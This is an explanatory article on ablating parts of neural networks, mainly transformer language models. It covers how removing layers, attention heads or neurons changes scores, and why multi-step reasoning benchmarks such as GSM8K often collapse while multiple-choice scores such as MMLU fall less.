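# Interpreting changes in task scores after ablating parts of a neural network

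## What is ablation, and how is a model's performance scored afterwards?

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network and measuring how its scores on tasks change. The same removal can lower one score modestly and another to near zero. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell gradually as they removed more layers. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that require long written reasoning, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the researchers removed and how each test turns a model's output into a score.

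### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write a layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps. With h for the stream as it enters the layer:

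h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on, combines their information in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the parts that move information from one word to another. Some link a pronoun such as "her" to the noun it stands for.

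The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the list back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the activity of one neuron. There are far more neurons than heads or blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five small language models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

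### Removing a part

Because every part adds its output to the stream, taking a part out is simple. Let f(h) stand for everything a layer computes. The intact layer turns h into h + f(h). To ablate it, researchers leave out the second term:

h + f(h) becomes h

The layer then leaves the stream unchanged. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this with small pieces of code that intercept a layer's output while the model runs. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next test can start from the intact model.

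Researchers ablate smaller parts the same way. Ablating a head removes one term from the sum of the heads, and ablating an MLP block removes MLP(h′). To ablate a neuron, the researcher holds its activation at a fixed value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units of image classifiers this way in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. Zero is the simplest replacement value, but some researchers prefer an average or a value from another input, and the choice can change the result.

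The effects of a removal spread beyond the part itself. Written out in full, the stream after the last layer is

h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂) + …

where h₀ is the starting vector and h₁, h₂ and so on are the stream after each layer. Suppose a researcher deletes layer 2. The contribution of layer 1 stays exactly as it was. Layer 3, however, now receives h₁ where it would have received h₂, so its output changes too, and so does that of every layer above it. The score reflects the missing output of layer 2 together with whatever the later layers do differently in its absence.

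The drop is the intact model's score minus the ablated model's score on the same task. In symbols close to those of Li and Subramani, with M for the model, S for the set of ablated components and ∅ for "nothing ablated":

drop = accuracy(M, ∅) − accuracy(M, S)

Borobia and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers. Of these, 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and 6 use standard attention. Removing the 6 standard attention layers lowered the model's accuracy from 48.9% to 21.4% on MMLU and from 35% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

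"Attention off" refers to different ablations in the experiment's two hybrid models. In Qwen3.5, it removes each of the six layers whole, including its MLP block, while in Falcon-H1 it removes only the attention path and leaves the rest of the layer running. Borobia and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the size of the damage between the two models.

### What researchers use ablation for

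One purpose of ablation is to find out what a component does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this use to a dispute over attention weights. Early researchers plotted which words an attention head weighted and used the plots to explain the model's behaviour. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions, so a plot could not show which patterns the model relied on. In the same year, Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, by setting their outputs to zero and recording the fall in accuracy.

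Engineers remove parts of a model so that it takes less compute to run, which they call pruning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing about a quarter of the layers made two models roughly 1.3 times as fast. Engineers want the model's score to drop as little as possible, and they don't need to know what the removed layers did. They often train the model further after pruning, which changes what its score measures. When Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1%. Training the pruned model on solutions written by the intact one raised its accuracy to 65.2%. That score also depends on what the remaining layers learned after the ablation, so only the 2.1% measures the effect of the ablation alone.

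Ablation can also test a claim about a circuit, a small set of components that researchers believe causes a particular behaviour. If the claim is right, removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour (the circuit is necessary), and removing everything else should preserve it (the circuit is sufficient). Removing any large set of components does some damage, so Li and Subramani subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

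Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" to mean training a new model with a feature left out of its design. Borobia and colleagues mention one such comparison that took 72 separately trained models, with six variants of linear attention in five proportions. The rest of the network can then adapt to the absence during training. After an ablation in the sense used here, the other components still have the weights they learned with the missing part in place. Ablation therefore tests whether this particular network depends on a component, and its performance may well collapse even if retraining would show that a new network can learn the task without that component.

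### From output to score

Tests of language models score answers in two main ways, and the difference matters a great deal after an ablation.

In option scoring, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to each option, and the model doesn't write an answer. For example, the question might be "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth. The software compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token after the question. The answer counts as right if B has the highest probability of the four, whether that is 90% or 2%. Where the options are whole sentences, the software can compare the probabilities of the sentences.

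In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a free-form response, and software extracts the final answer and checks it. Shrestha and colleagues show a pruned model's response to one such problem. Gary buys 4 chickens, and after two years he has 8 times as many. Each lays 6 eggs a day. How many eggs does he collect in a week? The correct working gives 32 chickens, 192 eggs a day and 1,344 eggs a week. The pruned model reached 32 chickens, but it calculated 32 × 6 as 364 and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. Its response scores zero, with no credit for the correct plan or first step.

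An output can also fail because it contains no answer that the software can find. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment in which attention heads drop out while a model is solving GSM8K problems. It distinguishes the two kinds of failure by counting how many outputs reach an answer line. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers so that an odd format alone would not lower the score.

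In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU under both rules. Under option scoring, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The subject matter was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. A researcher who had used only option scoring would have concluded that most of the deeper layers hardly matter for MMLU.

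The benchmarks below come up repeatedly in this literature. The chance level is the score to expect from guessing.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Usual scoring | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer knowledge questions in 57 subjects, four options each | Option scoring | 25% |
| ARC | Answer school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set, mostly with four options | Option scoring | About 25% |
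| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage | Option scoring | 25% |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems in several steps and give a number | Generated answer | About 0% |
| HumanEval+ | Complete a Python function from its opening lines and description | Generated code, which the software runs against tests | About 0% |

The meaning of a raw score depends on what guessing would earn. When Borobia and colleagues removed all 18 linear-attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, it scored 25.0% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so on both benchmarks the model had lost everything the test can detect. Its score fell 23.9 points on MMLU and 35 on GSM8K, but part of that difference exists only because MMLU started closer to its chance level. Correcting scores for chance at least partly solves this problem.

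### What a drop can establish

An ablation is an ordinary experiment in which the researcher changes one thing and keeps the weights, the questions and the scoring rule fixed. If the score falls by more than chance variation between questions would explain, the intervention caused the fall. Li and Subramani write the intervention as do(S ← 0), which is causal inference notation for "set the components in S to zero". The notation distinguishes the intervention from observing a case in which those components happened to be zero.

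Watching how a unit responds can be a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. Morcos and colleagues measured how selectively each unit of an image classifier responded to a single class of image, and then how much the loss (the network's error measure) rose when they ablated that unit. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less.

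Ablation can support a statement such as "setting this head to zero lowers GSM8K accuracy by 30 points". The claim "this head does the arithmetic" is much stronger, because a component may be indispensable to one task only because it is indispensable to every task. Borobia and colleagues removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6. Four of the trials averaged about 350, but the fifth, which removed the first layer, reached 204,370. A model in that state will fail at any task that needs coherent text, so its failure at arithmetic is poor evidence that the arithmetic happens in the first layer.

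Ablating components one at a time can also make important ones look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one lowers the score only a little, but removing both lowers it a lot. How much a component matters therefore depends on which other components are still active.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a single attention head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model, and from 68.8% to 1.4% in a second. The paper draws no conclusion from these drops, which don't establish that either model has a "reasoning head". The comparison used only three randomly chosen early-layer heads per model, and ablating one of those heads in the second model lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Nobody had checked whether the ablated models were reasoning badly or just failing to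 produce a readable answer. The paper recommends a comparison with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, along with a count of the outputs that contain an answer at all.

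## How far do scores fall on classification and on multi-step reasoning?

Researchers measured drops of this kind in image classifiers, which only have to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, before they turned to language models. Morcos and colleagues ablated units cumulatively, setting one randomly chosen unit after another to zero and recording the accuracy as they went. They tested a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and tried ten random orders. Accuracy started near 100%, because they scored the networks on their training images, and fell to chance when no units were left.

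Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on images with shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner under ablation than networks trained with correct labels. No pattern connects shuffled labels to the images, so a network can only memorise them. Both kinds of network started from almost the same score, so the score before ablation did not predict the difference.

### Damage that an average conceals

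A classifier's overall accuracy can barely change while its accuracy on a few classes falls sharply. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and then ablated its units one at a time. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

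The overall score barely moves because every class had the same number of test images, which makes overall accuracy the plain average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when ablated.

Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes' scores will fall by chance. But scores fell most on the classes in which the unit's preferred object matters, and chance wouldn't produce that pattern. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the 10 units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

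Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, guarded against luck by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on other images. They used a larger classifier, VGG-16, on the same 365 scenes. For each scene they scored a two-way test, such as "ski resort or not", in which guessing earns 50%. Zeroing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer lowered the ski resort score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Zeroing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the ski resort score fell only to 77.7%, while accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%.

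Classification scores can collapse after a small ablation if the removed units closely match the classes in the test. A benchmark score averaged over many classes or subjects will usually fall only slightly.

### Removing a quarter of a language model's layers

For language models, Shrestha and colleagues compared the two kinds of task across four models from different developers: Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each in the version tuned to follow instructions. They used three rules for choosing which layers to remove:

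- Block Influence removes the layers that change the residual stream least. The measure is the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter a layer and those that leave it, taken over a sample of text.
- Reverse order removes layers from the end of the model.
- The iterative rule tries removing each layer in turn, drops the one whose absence lowers a benchmark score least, and repeats the search on what remains.

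The seven classification benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag, the two ARC sets, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, and all used option scoring. The four generative benchmarks were GSM8K, the Python programming tests HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and XSUM, which tests summarization of news articles.

Shrestha and colleagues report retention, the pruned model's score divided by the intact model's score. They measured it after retraining each pruned model on the intact model's answers to general instructions. The table gives retention after they removed about 25% of the layers, chosen by Block Influence, and retrained on about 90,000 prompts from the Dolci dataset.

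| Model | Mean of seven classification benchmarks | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

All four models kept a larger share of their classification scores than of their mathematics and programming scores, but the gap varied a lot between models. Llama kept three quarters of its GSM8K score, while Gemma kept a quarter. Mistral kept 71.5% of its MBPP+ score, which looks good mainly because the intact model scored only about 13%, compared with 9.3% after ablation.

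Summarisation held up in three of the models but failed in Mistral, which kept 4% to 11% of its XSUM score under every layer rule and every retraining set that Shrestha and colleagues tried. Llama's summaries depended on the layer rule. With reverse order instead of Block Influence, its classification mean was almost the same, at 89.5%, but its XSUM retention was 2.9%, so comparing the two rules on classification alone would have missed the difference.

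The classification means also obscure a large loss on MMLU, where pruning cut Qwen's score from about 74% to 40.4%, or 54.5% of its original value. Chance on MMLU is 25%, so Qwen's margin over guessing fell from about 49 points to 15. It kept about 31% of that margin, close to the 32.9% of its GSM8K score that it retained. For this model and these two benchmarks, most of the apparent gap between classification and reasoning comes from points that a model can get by guessing.

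### GSM8K before retraining and after it

The retention figures include any performance that retraining restored. For GSM8K, Shrestha and colleagues also report scores from immediately after the layers were removed. Removing eight layers lowered Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%. Qwen's fall to 2.1% after losing seven layers is more surprising, because the researchers had chosen those layers by applying the iterative rule to GSM8K training problems, looking for the ones whose removal would lower the score least. However, the rule picks one layer at a time, so a less harmful set of seven may exist.

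The retraining that brought Qwen back to 65.2% used GSM8K itself. The intact model generated eight solutions to every training problem, about 60,000 in all, and the pruned model was trained on most of these, updating all of its weights. After the same retraining, Llama recovered to 51.5%, but Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

Training on the tested task did not give the best result for every model. Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the broader Dolci training. Mistral reached 28.5% when the researchers followed Dolci training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when this training went on too long. Therefore, 51.5% and 11.3% are not upper limits on recovery, and Shrestha and colleagues say they have not ruled out full recovery.

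Much more retraining did not restore the baseline scores either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as teacher. After Shrestha and colleagues added their own Dolci training, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which is 49.2% and 34.3% of the baseline.

This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because Minitron lost twice the share of layers and its developers chose which layers to remove and what data to train on differently. They also reported better results after further stages of training, including some on mathematics and code, but the public version has not had those stages. They might close more of the gap.

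Removing fewer layers lowers scores far less. After losing two layers chosen by Block Influence and getting the same retraining, Llama kept 93.2% of its GSM8K score and 81.1% of its HumanEval+ score. Qwen, pruned in reverse order, kept 94.6% of its GSM8K score without its last two layers, 42.2% without its last five and 15.3% without its last seven. Llama without its last two layers reversed the usual pattern, keeping 87.1% of its GSM8K score but only 3.7% of its XSUM score.

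### Removing one layer at a time

Removing a single layer is a gentler test than removing a quarter of them, and it can show which layers' removal lowers scores. Shrestha and colleagues did this for Qwen, Llama and Mistral without retraining, and scored each reduced model on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+. XSUM scores stayed mostly level, except when removing a layer made the model's writing worse in general.

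The sharp drops came at different layers in different models and tasks. Several early layers of Qwen and some deep layers of Llama could be removed with little effect on any of the three scores. The drops from individual layers can't simply be added up to predict the effect of a larger removal. Shrestha and colleagues use the sweep to find candidate failures, which they then look for in the models that lost a quarter of their layers.

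Song and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on GSM8K, using prompts with eight worked examples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the latter with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. Removing middle or deep layers caused sharp drops in both model families. On MMLU with option scoring, their largest drops came from removing the earliest layers (see the previous section). GSM8K accuracy therefore depends on some layers that look dispensable on MMLU.

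*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* showed MMLU falling gradually in Qwen3-8B, but multiple-choice scores can also drop suddenly. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), researchers successively removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on benchmarks that mainly test stored knowledge declined steadily, while MMLU stayed level until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply. Two models with other architectures, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, showed the same pattern. How gradual a decline looks depends on the model as well as the task, and an experiment that stops one layer before the drop will make pruning seem to have almost no effect on MMLU.

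*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) also reports two results that don't fit the division between classification and reasoning. Removing deep layers left MMLU scores unchanged over a wide range, while GSM8K scores began to fall with any removal at all. HellaSwag scores did too, even though HellaSwag is a classification task with a fixed set of options. And when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, their scores held up about as well as they had without written reasoning, though from a lower baseline.

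### Removing attention heads

Ablation can be more selective than removing a whole layer. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, removed a few per cent of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, choosing heads for their part in deduction.

The test problems list facts such as "M is true" and rules such as "If M then N", and the model has to determine whether some letter is true. It writes a proof step by step, following worked examples in the prompt. At each step it has to decide which known facts to use, whether it needs another fact, and which rule to apply.

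Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts to find the heads behind these choices. The prompts in each pair differed only in a detail that changes the correct choice, such as one fact or rule. They ran the model on the altered prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the original prompt, and measured how far the probability of the original choice recovered. For each kind of choice, they selected the highest-scoring heads for reading the relevant information and the highest-scoring heads for making the decision, with five of each in the Llama and Qwen models and eight of each in Phi-4. The heads for one kind of choice make up about 1% of the model's heads, and those for all three make up about 3%.

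They then set the selected heads to zero throughout the prompt and the answer. For comparison, they zeroed a random 3% of the heads and averaged the results of three draws.

The score on the synthetic proofs is the share of correct steps. The intact Qwen3-8B gets about 65% of the steps right and Llama about 50%. Setting all the selected heads to zero reduced every model's score to nearly zero. Zeroing only the heads for a single kind of choice also lowered the score significantly more than zeroing three times as many random heads.

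Nguyen and colleagues had found these heads using synthetic problems of the same form, so a large effect on such problems is expected. ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two established tests of logical deduction, are a better check, although the researchers used a similar prompt format for both. They report the same trend on these tests.

Without the selected heads, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter. These scores are much higher than those on the synthetic proofs, but they are below what guessing would earn, which is about 50% on ProntoQA, with its two possible answers, and 33% on ProofWriter, with three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy mainly to guesses at the end of an incorrect proof. The ablated models still laid out their proofs in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Counting correct steps therefore gives a score near zero, even though Phi-4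 gets 44.6% on ProntoQA when only the final answer is counted.

MMLU scores also fell. Removing the heads for one kind of choice did about as much harm as removing three times as many random heads, so each selected head did more harm on average than a random one. Removing all the selected heads lowered MMLU substantially more than removing the same number at random, so these heads contribute to more than formal deduction. The paper's introduction nevertheless calls the loss on general knowledge slight, which it may be compared with a collapse to zero.

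Ablating other heads can reduce reasoning accuracy only slightly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, ranked the heads of Gemma3-12B by how their activity changed while the model solved GSM8K problems. The ranking runs from heads that carry information only in combination with other heads to heads whose information largely duplicates what other heads carry. They ablated heads cumulatively from each end and in random order. Accuracy fell most when they started with the combining heads, moderately in random order, and least when they started with the duplicating heads. They computed the ranking from only 10 questions. They also tested the ablations only on mathematics, so the result shows that heads differ in importance for GSM8K but not whether the same heads matter for classification.

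The table below collects scores from these experiments, in per cent. The MMLU baseline follows from the retention that Shrestha and colleagues report.

| Task | Removed components | Scoring rule | Baseline | Ablated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 scenes | 20 units of VGG-16 | One class out of 365 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| Ski resort or not | The same 20 units | One answer out of two | 81.4 | 53.5 |
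| MMLU | 8 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then Dolci retraining | Option scoring | About 68 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 8 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then Dolci retraining | Generated answer | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 8 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, no retraining | Generated answer | 79.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 7 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, no retraining | Generated answer | 89.4 | 2.1 |
| Synthetic proofs | About 3% of the heads of Qwen3-8B | Share of correct steps | About 65 | Near 0 |

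## Why does the same ablation hurt some tasks more than others?

Ablation may hurt multi-step reasoning scores more than classification scores partly because of how the tasks are tested. A long answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake, while a multiple-choice answer can stay correct even after considerable damage to the network. The ablation may also destroy an ability that only some tasks need. A collapse in GSM8K scores may involve several of these causes.

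### Errors compound over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. It then solves a problem of t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how small changes in accuracy per step produce large changes in the length of task a model can complete.

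| Accuracy per step | Eight-step problems solved | Longest problem solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 34 steps |
| 80% | 17% | 3 steps |
| 60% | 2% | 1 step |

An ablation that reduces accuracy per step from 98% to 80% lowers the score by 18 points on a one-step test and 68 points on an eight-step test. Much of this difference comes from exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for getting seven steps out of eight right. Concern about such scores goes back at least to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023). Shrestha and colleagues cite it for the point that a test requiring many generated tokens can hide an ability the model still has.

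Exact matching can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues gave credit for each correct step of a proof, and the scores still fell to nearly zero.

A large drop in score on short problems also requires severe damage to each step. If a GSM8K problem takes four steps, Llama's score of 79.3% before ablation corresponds to an accuracy of about 94% per step. Its score of 0.9% after losing eight layers corresponds to about 31% per step. Compounding magnifies the loss but doesn't explain why most individual steps now fail.

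Compounding explains the differences better when the damage is milder. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, removed 22.9% of the neurons in every MLP block of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. They chose the neurons that contributed least while the model processed its own solutions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and 14.0 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

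The same increase in errors per step could account for most of the difference between a 3-point drop on MATH-500 and a 14-point drop on AIME. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log(score) = t × log(p). If the ablation multiplies log(p) by a factor k, the ablated score is the baseline raised to the power k, whatever the number of steps. For small error rates, k is roughly the factor by which errors per step increase. On MATH-500 the score fell from 92.9% to 89.8%, which gives k ≈ 1.46. With the same k, the predicted score on AIME is 35.8%, close to the ablated model's 35.5% (the intact model scored 49.5%). On GSM8K the predicted score is 82.4%, but the ablated model scored 85.7%. Two predictions, one of them off by 3 points, are only weak support, and each benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty.

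The assumptions behind the formula also fail in practice, and the failures don't all push in the same direction:

- A model that notices and fixes half of its mistakes raises its effective accuracy from 80% to 90% per step, and solves 43% of eight-step problems where the formula gives 17%. An ablation can damage this ability too. Wang and colleagues report that removing layers makes models reflect less on their own reasoning.
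- Steps can differ in difficulty. If four of the eight steps never fail and the other four succeed 60% of the time, the average is still 80%, but the model solves only 13% of the problems.
- Problems can differ as well. A model with 98% accuracy per step on half of the problems and 62% on the other half also averages 80%, and it solves 44% of them.

Repeated attempts give a rough test of whether a model's failures are independent random errors. If they are, a model that solves a problem 17% of the time has over a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 32 attempts at each AIME24 problem. After they removed two or more layers, the model scored substantially below the intact model, and more attempts did not close the gap. Random errors at that rate would not leave such a gap. Either the ablated model almost never solves some of these problems,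 or it repeats the same mistakes on them.

### Option scoring needs only the right ranking

In the earlier question about the planet closest to the Sun, suppose the intact model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 15%, 70%, 10% and 5%. If an ablation changes these to 30%, 34%, 20% and 16%, the right answer, B, is still the most likely. Its lead over A has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 4, but the model's score is the same.

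The larger the gap between the two most likely options, the more an ablation can shift their probabilities without changing the answer. Let g be the logarithm of the first option's probability minus the logarithm of the second's, before the ablation. The second option overtakes the first only if the ablation lowers this difference by more than g, so an ablation that widens the gap leaves the first option ahead of the second.

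Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this account on 802 copies of 19 language models, altered in ways including layer removal, deleted weights and random noise. Felicio gave the original and the altered copy the same text and counted how often their most probable next token differed. The share of tokens that differed closely matched the total variation between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The median ratio was 1.05, so a model whose probabilities have moved by a total variation of 0.1 changes about one top choice in ten. Where the two most probable tokens had similar probabilities, about half of the shifts narrowed the gap and half widened it.

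Felicio did not follow the changed tokens through to changed answers, so the experiment supports the role of margins without predicting a benchmark score.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that correct answers to multiple-choice questions tend to have larger margins than wrong ones. On MMLU, the probability of Llama2-70b's top option exceeded that of the next option by an average of 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. They then quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

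On a multiple-choice task, wrong answers that become right can offset much of the loss from right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and ablation makes 3 of those answers wrong and changes about 5.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Each changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so the model gains about 1.8 right answers. Its score falls by only 1.2 points, although more than eight answers have changed. On GSM8K, a changed wrong answer is much less likely to become right, because nearly every other number is also wrong.

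Dutta and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the one under quantization when they removed the last layers of Llama2-13b. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while the number of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes the same dependence on margins when researchers only reorder the options. Answers change mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

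Ranking also matters when a model writes text. If the software always picks the most probable token, a weaker preference for the right token is harmless as long as that token stays ahead. But that token has to beat the entire vocabulary, not just three other letters, and this has to happen for every token that matters to the solution. Many tests instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did for their reasoning tests. Then a token whose probability has fallen from 70% to 34% appears about half as often, even if it is still the most probable.

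The most direct evidence on scoring rules comes from Song and colleagues' MMLU comparison. Middle and deep layers mattered much more when the models had to write out their answers than they did under option scoring. Scoring the probability of a continuation token by token gave results similar to option scoring.

They also varied the task while keeping option scoring, removing one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. Removing early layers lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, or by up to 50 on a second accuracy measure based on cross-entropy. Removing middle or late layers had almost no effect. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical problems, the largest drops were only 6 and 8 points on the same two measures, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. On a task that involved looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs, removing one of the first few layers lowered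 the score by up to 80 points.

Option scoring doesn't protect a model from severe damage, and mathematical tasks don't always lose the most points, since HellaSwag lost far more than MathQA. Removing certain single layers lowered the same Llama model's GSM8K score by 60 points or more when it had to write out its reasoning. MathQA is also mathematical, so the subject alone doesn't explain why it lost only 8 points. A low baseline may explain some of the difference, because a model that starts near chance on MathQA has few points to lose.

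### The ablation removes a skill that the task needs

Tasks require different skills, such as arithmetic for word problems and correct syntax for programs. If an ablation destroys one of these skills, scores will drop on every task that depends on it, but may not change on knowledge questions.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic without asking for written reasoning. They gave models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama sharply lowered both the probability of the correct digit and the share of problems on which it ranked first. Removing corresponding layers also lowered GSM8K scores. The loss on the arithmetic problems could not have come from errors compounding over written steps or from damage caused by earlier output, because the model had to produce only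 one token.

Removing a quarter of the layers from three models reduced their average accuracy on this test to 29%. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama ended at about 50%, compared with about 60% when intact. Removing half of Llama's layers to make the Minitron model reduced accuracy from 58% to 13%, barely above the 10% expected from picking a digit at random, and extensive retraining did not restore the model's arithmetic.

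The remaining loss may not be a lower bound on the errors that pruning adds to longer mathematical reasoning, although Shrestha and colleagues treat it as one. The intact Llama fails about 40% of these small sums but still solves 79.3% of GSM8K, presumably because a written solution lets it calculate 7 + 5 = 12 before subtracting 6. In the first-token test, it has to do both operations before it writes anything. An ablation could ruin this kind of mental arithmetic while doing less harm to written arithmetic. Written arithmetic also fails after pruning, as when the pruned model wrote 32 × 6 = 364, but a few examples can't establish how often.

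Programs are a second case, because running them shows what kind of error they contain. In one example, a pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, and the mismatched bracket stops the whole program from running. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets. Undefined variables and other syntax errors also appeared, and some persisted after retraining. The retrained Qwen also had problems beyond syntax, since it produced valid code on HumanEval+ much more often than correct solutions.

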